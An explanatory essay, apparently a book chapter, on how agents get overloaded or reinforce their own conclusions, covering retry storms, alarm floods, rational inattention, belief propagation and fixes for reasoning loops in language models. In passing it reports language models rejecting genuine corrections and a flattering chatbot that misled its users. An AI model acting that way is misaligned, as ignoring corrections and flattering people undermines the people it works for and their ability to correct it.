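Models tend to repeat themselves when they have difficulty. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that interprets repetition as a fallback for when models can't find a plausible way to continue. This fits the finding, in the section on loops, that most models loop more on harder problems. But neither result shows that a crowded context starts a loop, because a problem can be hard without involving too much text.

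The next link is better established. Each copy of a sentence generally makes another copy more likely, and models that receive a correction halfway through their reasoning often reject it and continue to rely on their earlier reasoning.

The extra text may then prolong the failure by overloading the model, but the evidence for this is still only by analogy. In experiments, small models solve problems less well when thousands of blank spaces separate the question from the evidence, so thousands of repeated words might make it harder for a model to escape the loop. However, researchers added the filler in those experiments, whereas a looping model produces the repeated text itself. An experimenter could test the idea by taking a stuck model and either deleting the repeated text or replacing it with neutral text of the same length. If only deletion freed the model, length would be part of the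 problem. If both did, copying would be enough to explain the loop.

Long reasoning can overload the computers that run a model. Zhang and colleagues report that when DeepSeek launched its R1 model, heavy traffic and chains of thought that needed more computation than expected together used up the available capacity and disrupted the service. They also warn that people can design inputs to make models reason at excessive length. If users or programs respond to slow answers by asking again, they could cause an ordinary retry storm.

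It is hard to tell whether a loop inside the model has outlived its trigger, because the hard problem that started it is still present. The earlier QwQ-32B case comes closest to removing the trigger. QwQ-32B took over a weaker model's repetitive text and got stuck in the same loop, even though the weaker model was no longer doing the reasoning. This resembles a metastable failure as Farahbakhsh and colleagues define it, at least until the model reaches its token limit. It does not meet the 2022 survey's definition, because there is no evidence that QwQ-32B was overloaded.

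## Ways to prevent overload

Operators usually end a retry storm by turning users away or restarting machines. Limiting the work before the storm begins is less disruptive. A designer can make an agent rank its inputs, refuse some of them, or stop reading and thinking sooner. Any of these limits may cause the agent to ignore something it needed.

### Refusing work early

The cure for receive livelock is to stop accepting packets that the computer can't finish. In Mogul and Ramakrishnan's new version of the router software, an interrupt only wakes a program that handles packets, and then:

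1. Interrupts from that network connection stay off until the program has dealt with the waiting packets.
2. The program takes a limited number of packets from each connection in turn, and gives outgoing packets a turn too.
3. It takes each accepted packet as far as it can, instead of leaving it in a queue halfway.
4. If packets still arrive too fast, the network hardware runs out of space and drops the rest, which costs the processor nothing.

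These changes stopped the livelock in plain routing but not in routing with the firewall program, because packets still had to queue for the firewall. Mogul and Ramakrishnan therefore made the router stop accepting packets when that queue was 75% full and start again when it fell to 25%. The livelock disappeared and peak output rose.

The new software could still starve other programs of processor time. While the router forwarded a flood of packets at full speed, a calculation running on the same computer made no measurable progress. Capping the share of processor time spent on packets fixed this for a person sitting at the machine, but anyone connecting over the network still had trouble because the router was dropping many packets.

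### When refusing is expensive

The router's hardware drops packets without extra work, but many servers must read a request before they can reject it. *Handling Overload*, a chapter by Google engineers on running large services, explains that a server can become overloaded while spending most of its time rejecting requests.

Suppose a server can process 1,000 requests a second, and rejecting one takes a fifth as much work as processing it. If 3,000 arrive each second, the server can process only 500, because rejecting the other 2,500 takes half its time. If 5,000 arrive, rejecting them takes all its time.

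Google's solution is to make the client programs hold requests back. Each client counts the requests it has tried to make in the last two minutes and the number that the server accepted. It then drops each new request itself with probability

max(0, (requests − *K* × accepts)/(requests + 1)).

If the server accepts everything and *K* is 2, this probability is zero. Under heavy overload, the client sends only about *K* requests for each one the server accepts. When *K* is 2, the server rejects one request for each one it processes, so the server in the example processes about 833 requests a second however many users make. When *K* is 1.1, it rejects one for every ten it processes, and processes about 980 a second.

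Google generally prefers a *K* of 2, despite the wasted work, because clients that send more requests detect sooner when the server has room again. The method may work poorly for clients that rarely send requests, since they have little recent data on the server's state.

### Limits on retries and queues

Google limits retries in two ways. A client tries each request at most three times, and it retries only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. With the first limit alone, retries can nearly triple the load. Adding the second limit holds the load to about 1.1 times what it would be without retries.

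By the rule in the last section, a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second is safe from a retry storm at normal loads of up to about 333 requests a second with the first limit, and about 909 with both. The server in the earlier example normally received 700, so it would have recovered by itself with both limits in place.

Retries can also multiply as a request passes through several layers of programs. If three layers each try three times, a single request can become 27 attempts at the bottom layer. To prevent this, Google lets only the layer directly above the overloaded one retry. Its servers can also return an error that means clients should not retry.

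Spacing out retries can also help prevent overload. A case study in Google's *Managing Load*, reproduced on the website High Scalability, describes an overload of the mobile game Pokémon GO. Players' phones began retrying failed requests at the same moments, and the game's servers kept timing out. Google's engineers capped traffic to the game, which let its developer, Niantic, restore service and add capacity. Niantic later made the phones wait longer after each failure, up to a maximum, and added a random delay so that they would not all retry together.

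A short queue is another safeguard, because it prevents a server from working on requests that clients have already abandoned. However, it turns away some requests during brief bursts that a longer queue could have absorbed. Isaacs and colleagues used a mathematical model of the simulated server described earlier to find where recovery became unlikely, which was at about 40 requests in the queue with at least 30 more waiting to retry. The model gives such estimates in seconds, whereas a realistic test takes hours, but its figures become less accurate as retries increase.

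### Choosing which requests to lose

A server that has to drop requests should drop the least important ones first. Google gives each request one of four levels of importance. When a customer exceeds a quota, Google rejects requests at one level only if it is already rejecting all those at lower levels. When one program calls another to handle a request, the new request keeps the original's level, so a minor task can't become important by passing through other programs.

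A request can be urgent without being important. Search suggestions are useful only if they appear almost instantly as someone types, but Google readily drops them under heavy load because the search works without them.

Quotas protect customers from one another, but they can leave capacity unused. In Google's example, a service with 10,000 processors gives its four largest customers quotas that add up to 13,000. This makes better use of the processors as long as the customers are busiest at different times. If all four use their full quotas at once, the service is overloaded.

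A server can sometimes give an answer that takes less work to produce instead of refusing a request. For example, it can search a small part of a collection, or use a local copy that may be slightly out of date. Users may not notice that the answer is worse, which is convenient for the operator but risky for users who rely on it.

### Limits on alarms

Refinery operators can't reject alarms the way a server rejects requests, so engineers have to limit how many alarms the plant produces. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, reproduces definitions from two industry guides, ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191. Under these definitions, an alarm should indicate a problem that requires the operator to act, and an alarm flood is a period with more alarms than the operator can manage, such as more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

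An article hosted by the equipment maker Emerson gives typical targets based on these guides and a related international standard:

| Measure for one operator | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | under 288 | over 432 |
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1–2 | over 3 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | over 10 |
| Share of time in flood | under 1% | over 5% |

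The daily target allows one alarm every five minutes. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, chemical plants commonly produce thousands of alarms a day, and operators can perhaps handle ten in ten minutes for a short time if the alarms are simple.

Average alarm rates can hide the most serious floods. The operators at Milford Haven faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, about 25 times the flood threshold. A plant with one such flood a month and few other alarms would easily meet the targets for average rates and would be in flood for only 0.03% of the time. It would exceed only the limit on alarms in any ten minutes.

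To meet the targets, engineers review the alarms one by one, remove those that need no response, and rank the rest, a process called alarm rationalisation. The safety consultancy exida reports that after a gas-well blowout killed five workers in Oklahoma in 2018, the US Chemical Safety Board listed the lack of such a review among the contributing factors. This supports the case for reviewing alarms, but the targets measure an operator's workload rather than safety, and one accident can't show how many accidents a plant would avoid by meeting them.

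Filtering out false alarms can also remove real ones. Suppose a hospital monitor sounds 100 alarms a day and 89 are false, the share Drew and colleagues found for the abnormal-rhythm alarms they checked. A filter that removes 80% of the false alarms and 2% of the real ones would leave about 29 alarms a day, and the share that are real would rise from 11% to 38%. But it would silence a real alarm every four or five days. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous a missed alarm is and how many real alarms nurses already miss because of the false ones.

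### Paying for information

In the economic theory of rational inattention, it takes effort for an agent to absorb information. The agent maximises its expected gain minus a fixed penalty for each bit.

Suppose a prospector knows that one of two fields holds oil, and each is equally likely to be the one. Drilling the right field earns $100,000. Someone who is right with probability *p* has taken in at least

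1 + *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*) bits.

Certainty takes 1 bit and a guess takes none. Each extra point of accuracy is worth $1,000, but the number of bits it takes grows as accuracy rises. It pays to continue until price × log<sub>2</sub>(*p*/(1 − *p*)) equals $100,000, so the best odds of being right are 2 to the power of $100,000/price:

| Price per bit | Best odds | Accuracy | Bits used | Net gain | Net gain with certainty |
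|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2:1 | 66.7% | 0.08 | $58,500 | $0 |
| $50,000 | 4:1 | 80% | 0.28 | $66,100 | $50,000 |
| $25,000 | 16:1 | 94.1% | 0.68 | $77,200 | $75,000 |

A guess earns $50,000 on average, so at $50,000 per bit, finding out for certain is no better than guessing. At that price, a prospector who is already more than 80% sure of one field should drill it without looking further. Ignoring information that seems free can therefore be sensible, as it may be for the shopper who reads two labels out of twelve.

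In *A Study on Information-Efficient Inference in Human Decision-Making*, an undergraduate thesis, Li (2025) tested a similar idea. People briefly saw five shapes and guessed which of two horses the shapes pointed to. Li ran four versions of the task, each with 60 people, varying conditions such as viewing time and reward. Li then calculated how much information each person's answers carried about the shapes, and the highest accuracy possible with that much information. Most people came close to this limit.

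People's errors were mostly no larger than their use of information implied, but this doesn't show that they were economising. Li measured information from the answers alone, so a person who studies every shape and then answers somewhat erratically can look the same as one who deliberately studies less.

Rational inattention also leaves out the work of reasoning. Mr Green already had every fact about his taxes, so in this theory he had no more information to acquire, but he still had to work out what followed from those facts.

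### When more thinking is worth the time

The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's choice minus the loss caused by the delay. An agent should continue thinking only while this value is positive.

Suppose a driver can choose road A, which takes 30 minutes, or road B, which is equally likely to take 20 or 50. Road B averages 35 minutes, so without checking the traffic the driver should take A. Checking would reveal how long B will take. There is a 50% chance that B will take 20 minutes, in which case the driver would switch to B and save 10 minutes. Checking therefore saves 5 minutes on average and is worthwhile if it takes less than that.

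Now suppose B is equally likely to take 32 or 38 minutes. B still averages 35, and the driver still doesn't know how long it will take, but checking is worthless because A is faster either way. Resolving uncertainty helps an agent only if the answer could change what it does.

Calculating the value of every possible line of thought could take longer than the thinking itself, so a practical program usually looks only one step ahead. This can make it stop too soon. Suppose a driver can take route A, which takes 30 minutes, or route B, which takes 20 minutes if two bridges are both open and 50 otherwise. Each bridge is open half the time, independently of the other, and checking one takes a minute. Even if the first bridge is open, B still averages 35 minutes, so a driver who looks only one step ahead will take A without checking. But checking the first bridge, and then the second if the first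 is open, takes 1.5 minutes on average and saves 2.5, because both bridges are open a quarter of the time and B is then 10 minutes faster.

### Having an answer ready

An anytime algorithm avoids some of this planning by always keeping a usable answer and improving it while time remains. A route planner might start with any route that reaches the destination and keep looking for a shorter one. If the driver has to leave early, they can take the shortest route found so far.

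In Russell and Subramanian's example, where the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, the best single procedure had an expected value of 0.25. Suppose one program could instead produce an answer worth 0.2 after 2 seconds, then improve it to 0.5 after 5 seconds and 0.7 after 7. Its expected value would be 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.37.

This gain depends on reusing earlier work. If the agent ran the 2-second procedure and then started the 5-second one from scratch, the better answer would be ready only after 7 seconds. Running both would then be worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, no more than the 5-second procedure alone.

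Some methods need a fixed amount of time and give no answer until it ends. To have an answer ready if it is interrupted, an agent can run such a method repeatedly, for 1 second, then 2, then 4, then 8, and so on. These runs end after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. If someone interrupts just before 15 seconds have passed, the agent has the answer from the 4-second run. After the first second, the agent always has an answer from a run at least a quarter as long as the time that has passed.

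A chain of thought is not an anytime algorithm if the model reaches no usable answer until the end. The planning agent in the real-time games therefore needed a reactive partner that always had a move ready.

### Giving a language model less to read

Retrieval filters text by searching a large collection and putting only the passages that seem relevant into the model's context window. When Arjmandi's puzzles were hidden in old books, even a perfect filter gave a clear benefit only to the weaker models.

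Removing text that a model needs does much more harm than leaving irrelevant text in. When Arjmandi cut a quarter of each prompt from the middle, GPT-5.5's score dropped from 0.921 to 0.700. He also asked four models to follow connections through a long list of links. Cutting three quarters of the list regardless of content lowered every model's score by 0.35 to 0.43, while cutting only irrelevant links gave none of them a statistically clear improvement.

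GPT-5.5 scored 0.950 on the shortest old-book prompts with the facts kept and 0.308 with the middle cut out, which allows a rough estimate of how reliable a filter must be. If a filter keeps the facts with probability *r*, the expected score is 0.950*r* + 0.308(1 − *r*), which exceeds the 0.933 for full prompts only if *r* is above about 97%. The same calculation gives 98% for Claude Opus 4.7, but only 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An imperfect filter may therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one on the same task. Half of these prompts were shorter than about 7,000 tokens, so filtering might help a strong model more on much longer text.

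### Restating the evidence

A model can also do its own filtering. Du and colleagues asked a model to copy out the relevant evidence from a long prompt. They then gave it a new, short prompt containing only that evidence and the question. These are Mistral 7B's scores on school mathematics, with essays as filler:

| Tokens of input added | Answering directly | Restating the evidence first |
|---|---|---|
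| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

Restating the evidence raised the score by 31.2 points on the longest prompts. It also raised the score by 5.6 points on prompts with no filler, so not all of the gain came from avoiding the effects of a long context.

The benefit was smaller for GPT-4o, a stronger model, on questions about collections of documents. Its score rose from 68.4% to 72.4% on the harder of two sets, with 32,000 tokens of text, and stayed at 88.2% on the easier set, with 128,000 tokens.

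The method fails if the model copies the wrong evidence, because the second prompt gives it no chance to find what it missed. Du and colleagues excluded open models from the document tests because poor retrieval made them do worse than when they answered directly. Restating the evidence also doesn't reduce how much the model reads, because it must still process the long text once.

### Summaries, helpers and shorter lists of tools

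An agent that works for hours can fill its context window with its own history. A common remedy is to replace the older part with a summary, which frees space but may leave out something important. Suppose a user asks an agent at the start never to delete any files, and each summary has a 98% chance of preserving that instruction. After 20 rounds of summarising, the chance that the instruction remains is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67%. With ten such instructions, each lost independently, the chance that all of them remain is less than 2%.

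The designer can avoid this by keeping fixed instructions and current facts in a separate list that the software never summarises. The choice of items matters, since in Serval's bookkeeping experiment reminders of the count helped but reminders of the rules did harm. (Summaries can also carry the agent's own mistakes forward, and the next section covers ways to remove these.)

Another remedy is to give each subtask its own context. A main agent planning a trip could delegate the hotel search to a helper agent, which reads fifty pages of listings in its own context and returns one recommendation. This keeps the main agent's context short, but the main agent doesn't receive the options the helper rejected, and the helper doesn't receive any details the main agent left out of the request. If the request doesn't mention that the traveller uses a wheelchair, the helper may choose a hotel without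 step-free access.

Helpers also let each agent have fewer tools, although in the simulated smartphone tests only the weaker model clearly benefited from them. A single agent can instead start with a short list of likely tools and search for others when it needs them. It then has less to read, but it may use an unsuitable tool from the list instead of searching for a better one.

### Deciding what to ignore

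Choosing what to ignore also takes capacity. Suppose a clerk can answer ten letters an hour, spending six minutes on each, but 20 arrive every hour. If it takes a minute to read a letter and judge its importance, sorting them all takes 20 minutes and leaves time for fewer than seven replies. Sorting is better than answering ten letters at random only if the chosen letters are, on average, more than one and a half times as important as the average letter. If 60 letters arrive, the clerk spends the whole hour sorting and answers none, like the livelocked router.

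The clerk could save time by deciding which letters to sort, but that decision takes time, and so does deciding how to make it. The clerk therefore never seems able to justify starting work.

Bounded optimality avoids this regress by judging the whole program instead of each decision. The clerk doesn't need to prove that a sorting rule is worth the time it takes. The rule is good if it lets the clerk get more useful work done in the same hours than any other rule would. Sorting time counts against the rule automatically, because it leaves less time for replies.

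In practice, the designer chooses a simple limit in advance. If the clerk sorts at most 20 letters an hour and leaves the rest unopened, 40 minutes always remain for replies. Following such a rule takes almost no capacity. Mogul and Ramakrishnan's router, for example, only had to check how full a queue was. One of Google's tests averages the number of tasks ready to run over time, so that a brief spike doesn't count, and compares it with the number of processors.

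An imperfect limit can still prevent overload. Mogul and Ramakrishnan say they chose 75% and 25% arbitrarily, but the livelock still disappeared. Training can also find a rule that a designer would struggle to write down, such as one for deciding when a position in Frogger needs more thought. Most of the work of learning such a rule happens before the agent has to use it.

A rule chosen in advance can go out of date. Google's engineers found that the number of requests a second was often a poor measure of load, because a new version of a program could suddenly change how much work each request needed. They now usually measure processor time instead. The clerk's rule has a similar weakness, since a change in the mail could put the most urgent letters among those left unopened. Opening a few of the unopened letters at random each day would show how often this happens, though the clerk would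 write one or two fewer replies.

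## Ways to prevent self-reinforcing inference

Ignoring some inputs protects an agent from overload, but it doesn't stop the agent from mistaking its own earlier conclusions for independent evidence. To prevent self-reinforcing inference, a designer has to keep the agent's conclusions from returning to it as evidence, or make sure the agent gives them no weight when they do.

### Recording where beliefs came from

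If every survey report carries a serial number, a prospector can see that a photocopy has the same number as the original. A program can detect repeated evidence in a similar way by attaching to each belief a list of the observations behind it, known as its provenance. When the program combines two beliefs, it merges their lists and counts each observation only once.

This would have helped Ana, whose survey came back to her through Ben and Carla. Carla's message would now give odds of 3:1 for oil and name Ana's survey as the source, so Ana would add nothing and stay at 75%. Lists also help when only part of a message is new. If Carla had her own survey, with odds of 2:1 against oil, she would send Ana a total of 0.41 in log-odds and list both surveys. Ana could subtract her own 1.10 and add the remaining −0.69. But if both their totals included a third survey whose strength neither of them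 knew, Ana could see the overlap from the lists but would not know how much to subtract.

Truth maintenance applies the same idea to programs like Doyle's, which either accept a claim or don't. When a source withdraws a claim, the program can suspend every belief that depended on it, then restore only those it can derive again from what remains. In Doyle's example, the last withdrawal suspends both *x* = 1 and *y* = 3. The program could restore each only by first restoring the other, so it drops both. If a separate witness had confirmed that *x* = 1, the program would restore that belief and then derive *y* = 3 from it.

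These records take up space, since a conclusion based on a thousand readings needs a thousand labels. They also work only if everyone who passes on a message names its source. If one person just says "I hear there's oil", later listeners can't trace the claim. Labels also can't reveal shared errors, because two surveys made with the same faulty instrument have different serial numbers and so appear independent.

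### Assuming the worst

Trackers that cannot trace their estimates can use covariance intersection, the cautious rule that followed the turning van in the simulation by Forsling and colleagues. It combines two variances as

1/*P* = *w*/*P*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *w*)/*P*<sub>2</sub>,

where *w* is between 0 and 1, and the program picks the value that gives the smallest overall variance. The usual rule for independent estimates gives both of them full weight, whereas here the weights add up to 1.

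In the earlier example, the car and the truck each held an estimate with a variance of 4. The new rule gives *w*/4 + (1 − *w*)/4 = 1/4, so the combined variance is still 4, whatever *w* is. It correctly stays at 4 however many times they exchange estimates, so a new measurement with a variance of 4 still gets the correct weight of 50%.

If two trackers each have an error variance of 4 and average their estimates equally, the true variance of the average is 2(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. That is 4 if the errors are identical and 2 if they are independent. Trackers that don't know ρ can't safely report a variance below 4. Even 4 is safe only if neither tracker has understated its own variance.

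This method wastes information when the sources really are independent. The average then has a true variance of 2, but the trackers still assign it a variance of 4. They therefore give the next measurement a weight of 50% instead of 33%, which leaves a true variance of 1.5 instead of 1.33. The estimate is only slightly worse, but the trackers calculate its variance as 2 and may wait for more data than they need.

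The rule is more useful when the sources provide different information. Suppose the car's estimate has a variance of 1 along the road and 9 across it, and the truck's has the reverse. With *w* at one half, the combined variance is 1.8 in each direction, a total of 3.6 compared with 10 for either estimate alone. If the errors were known to be independent, the combined variance could be 0.9 in each direction.

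A prospector who follows the same principle averages the log-odds from two reports instead of adding them. He correctly stays at 75% when the second report is a photocopy of the first, but he also stays at 75% after a hundred independent positive surveys. This would be a very poor rule for anyone who can find out where the reports came from.

### Subtracting the echo

A program that passes messages around a fixed network can learn how much of each message is an echo. In ordinary belief propagation, node X leaves out of its message to Y only what Y told it directly, so information can still return through a third node. Bouttier, Jardri and Denève (2024), in *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, make the amount adjustable. On the log-odds scale, X computes

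*B*<sub>X</sub> = κ × (X's own evidence + all messages to X),

message to Y = *F*(*B*<sub>X</sub> − α × message from Y),

where *F* weakens the result according to the strength of the link. Ordinary belief propagation sets α and κ to 1. Jardri and Denève's 2013 model of psychosis kept κ at 1 and used an α below 1, so that part of each message came straight back. Raising α above 1 subtracts more than Y sent, which can make up for the part that will return the long way round.

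In the earlier triangle of oil fields, each link favoured a match by 4:1 and only one field had a survey. Setting α to about 1.46 and leaving κ at 1 nearly removes the error:

| Confidence in oil | Correct | Ordinary | α = 1.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed field, survey of 3:1 | 75% | 83% | 75% |
| Each of the other two fields | 70% | 76% | 71% |
| Surveyed field, survey of 9:1 | 90% | 95% | 90% |

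The same α works for both surveys because the size of the echo depends mainly on the links.

Bouttier and colleagues give two ways to learn these settings. The first adjusts them to reduce the squared error between the network's beliefs and the exact answers, but exact answers are too slow to compute for large, dense networks. The second feeds the network random noise, so what X sends to Y should be unrelated to what Y sent to X. If the two tend to rise and fall together, X is returning Y's own message, so this method raises α for that link. It lowers κ when a node's belief is stronger than its own evidence.

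Bouttier and colleagues tested circular belief propagation on random networks of nine yes-or-no claims, with 30 networks at each density of links. Ordinary belief propagation did fairly well with a fifth of the possible links present, but with three tenths or more it did very badly on at least some networks because the messages never settled. With settings learned from exact answers, the circular version stayed accurate even when every node was linked to every other. A more complicated method, loop-corrected belief propagation, did better on sparse networks and about equally well on dense ones. The settings learned from noise gave less accurate results, but they also worked on a network of 784 nodes that restored handwritten digits with half their pixels missing.

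They also proved that every network of this kind has settings that make the messages settle on a single answer, whatever the evidence. That answer may be wrong, since a κ close to zero makes the messages settle by keeping every belief near 50%. The settings fit only the network they were learned on, so the program has to relearn them if the links change. This makes the method unsuitable for a crowd of people who keep finding new sources of gossip.

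### Stopping loops in a language model

The simplest remedy for a reasoning loop is to raise the temperature so that the model no longer takes the same step every time. In the AIME tests by Pipis and colleagues, most loops disappeared at higher temperatures, but the small OpenThinker3 models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher model.

Their map experiments suggest that raising the temperature works well against small errors in learning but only disguises large ones. In a version where the training routes sometimes tried a wrong branch, a model that could not learn which branch was correct wrote an average of 67.4 tokens at a temperature of 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal only 72% of the time. When the model's probabilities were already nearly right, a higher temperature was enough for it to reach the goal almost every time, by routes no longer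 than they should have been. Duan and colleagues found that number loops persisted even at a temperature of 1, and they warn that more randomness often makes reasoning less accurate.

Software can also lower the probability of text that has already appeared. A penalty called DRY grows with the length of the passage that the model is copying, but certain tokens reset that length to zero. These tokens are common in tables and computer-readable records, where loops are also most common. Chen and Wang show that the penalty on such loops cannot exceed a fixed maximum. If that maximum were 10 in log-odds, a model whose log-odds of writing another copy are 6 would escape the loop, but one at 18 would still have odds of about 3,000:1 in favor of another copy.

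Chen and Wang added a penalty that depends on the number of repetitions. Together with DRY, it eliminated the loops that ran to the token limit in five models. However, DRY lowered reasoning accuracy by up to 14.2 points, perhaps because copying a long expression is often appropriate. Replacing DRY's length penalty with the count penalty avoided this loss, and only 1 of 1,800 structured outputs ran to the limit, but lists contained fewer new items.

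A detector can give a warning before the exact repetition begins. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to give each sentence a score, *x*, based on the model's internal state, with higher scores for states that resemble a loop. Their detector keeps a cumulative sum:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *x* − *r*),

where *r* is the average score in normal reasoning. If *r* is −2, a single sentence that scores 1 adds only 3, and later low scores can cancel it. Ten sentences in a row that score 0 add 20. The detector raises an alarm when *S* stays above a threshold for several sentences.

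Across eight models, Duan and colleagues' detector caught 64% to 76% of statement loops, typically 36 to 51 sentences before the repetition began. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of responses that did not loop. Half of the test responses looped, far more than in normal use. If 5% of responses loop, a detector with a 75% catch rate and a 30% false-alarm rate will raise about 38 correct alarms and 285 false ones in every 1,000 responses. Stopping the model at every alarm would therefore mostly interrupt responses that would not have looped. The main results also measure only detection, not whether a model recovers after an alarm.

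Changing the training text addresses the cause more directly. In the second map experiment, Pipis and colleagues made the training routes slightly less likely to return to a branch already tried. Under greedy decoding, the model then never revisited a branch and always reached the goal. They also suggest adding short hints to training text at points that are hard for a student model, but have not tested this. It is much easier to mark the branches already tried on a map than the ideas already tried in a proof.

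### Keeping old errors out of view

Self-conditioning requires a model's earlier errors to be in its context, so removing them should help. Sinha and colleagues tested this by limiting Gemma 3 12B's context to its most recent turns while it kept a running total. The model stayed accurate for longer as the number of turns in context was reduced.

Keeping only a short history works for a running total because each new total depends only on the previous total and the new word. It would not work for Serval's bookkeeping task, in which the model had to recognise codes from up to 300 steps earlier. A short history also can't repair a wrong total, because it must still include the last total.

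Reasoning before each answer also protected the Qwen3 models, but voting was much less effective. When Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B answer each turn several times and kept the most common answer, accuracy improved only slightly. One likely reason is that every answer came from the same model given the same history.

Deleting a whole draft also deletes whatever was right in it. Cheng and colleagues tried two ways to save the useful parts. In one, the model revised the draft before using it. In the other, it wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft, then used the strategy to pick out the steps worth keeping. These are the scores on hard science questions when the draft was wrong:

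| Model | No draft | Draft as it was | Draft revised | Draft filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2% | 35.7% | 46.9% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0% | 16.9% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 49.4% | 48.2% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 34.2% | 27.0% | 58.4% |

Filtering worked better than revising here, probably because the strategy came from a fresh start, while a model revising a wrong draft is still influenced by it. But filtering was less successful on questions about short computer programs, where Qwen3-32B scored 75.8% with no draft, 54.9% with a wrong one and 62.9% with a filtered one. Both methods at least double the computation.

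In most of these cases, the model would have done as well or better by ignoring the draft. But correct drafts generally help, and nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong.

### Training models to recover

Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch after finding an error in a draft, and to reuse the draft otherwise. They used 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts. When the model was given a wrong draft, its accuracy on the harder problems from the 2024 AIME contest rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it scored with no draft. On three other sets of contest problems, the gain was only 2 to 7 points. Training also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

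Nam and colleagues added artificial mistakes to the conversation during training and rewarded the model for reaching the right answer anyway. Compared with the same training without mistakes, this raised accuracy by 43% when the model later faced its own errors and by 60% when it faced a user's errors. These are relative gains, so a 43% gain would raise a model's accuracy from 40% to about 57%. Training on pairs of better and worse answers helped less, with gains of 34% and 35%.

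Such training may work by making a model trust earlier text less. This would help the model resist a user's mistaken suggestions, but could also lead it to ignore the user's corrections. Tests need to include both kinds of message, as Cheng and colleagues' study included both correct and incorrect drafts.

### An agent that checks itself

The easiest remedy would be to ask an agent whether its evidence is independent and its reasoning sound, but the agent has to answer using the same judgement that is in doubt. For example, a prospector who can't tell a photocopy of an old survey from a new survey may only become more confident when asked to look again.

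Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck their previous total on every turn and, if necessary, recalculate it from the beginning. This helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checking used up their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. *Know When to Stop* (2026) uses signs such as repetition and self-contradiction to train models not to overthink. It cites a large study in which models spent much of their reasoning confirming what they had already concluded, which rarely caught errors. Suppressing these checks cut the number of tokens by 20.3%.

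Even a correct check may not be enough to prevent self-reinforcing inference. GPT-OSS-20B still did badly after identifying a draft as wrong, so detecting an error and avoiding its influence are separate abilities.

How much a reviewer's approval should raise confidence in an answer depends on how often the reviewer approves wrong answers. Suppose it approves 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. An approval is then 4.75 times as likely if the answer is right, so it should raise a confidence of 75% to about 93%. But if the reviewer shares the misunderstanding behind the wrong answers, it may approve 95% of those too. Confidence should then stay at 75%, even though the reviewer's report would look the same.

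An experimenter can measure an echo without relying on the agent's assessment of itself. Bouttier and colleagues fed their network noise, so any pattern in the output had to come from the network. The same method works for a language model, as in Armstrong's experiment with supplied answers. These tests measure how strongly an agent responds to its own output in general, but they can't determine whether a particular conclusion is an echo.

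### Outside evidence, fresh contexts and separate judges

Outside evidence is the strongest remedy when available, because it doesn't depend on what the agent believes. A calculator gives the same total however confident the model is. In the bookkeeping experiment by Serval, the reminders that corrected the model's count came from software that always had the right number. This limits the remedy, because a designer who has such software could let it do the counting.

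Most tasks have no complete check of this kind. A programmer can run tests on new code, but the tests may miss the fault, especially if the same model wrote the code and the tests. An agent that chooses which evidence to look for can mislead itself with true facts, as the flattering chatbot misled its users. Evidence that the agent helped to create, like the second diner's review, is no longer independent. Evidence also helps only if the agent accepts it, and the models that Wu, Miroyan and colleagues interrupted often rejected genuine corrections.

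A fresh context removes the influence of earlier text without requiring anyone to know the right answer. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, did better by voting across separate attempts than by revising its own work. But the attempts all come from one model, so if it learned a false rule in training, it may apply that rule every time, and the majority will be wrong. Starting again also discards any correct work in the earlier context.

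A separate judge can catch errors that a model makes every time. For example, QwQ-32B escaped OpenThinker3-1.5B's contradiction, but got stuck in the same loop when it had to continue from the repeated text. Using a different model is therefore not enough if it has to read the text that caused the failure. Letting the judge solve the problem before it sees the first answer is safer, but takes about as much work as solving the problem twice.

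Separate judges are likely to share errors in these situations:

- They learned from the same text, or one learned from the other's output.
- They read the same draft before forming an opinion.
- They rely on the same faulty source or instrument.
- They have the same instructions, and the instructions are wrong.

A second copy of the same model is especially likely to share the first copy's errors. In the study by He, Shirado and colleagues, debates between two copies did not reliably prevent entrenchment.

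An operator can estimate how much two models' errors overlap by giving both the same problems with known answers. Suppose each gets 10% wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1% of the problems, so the second model will correctly answer nine tenths of the problems the first got wrong. If both are wrong on 8%, the second will correctly answer only a fifth of them. Adding more models with the same weakness won't help with that 8%.
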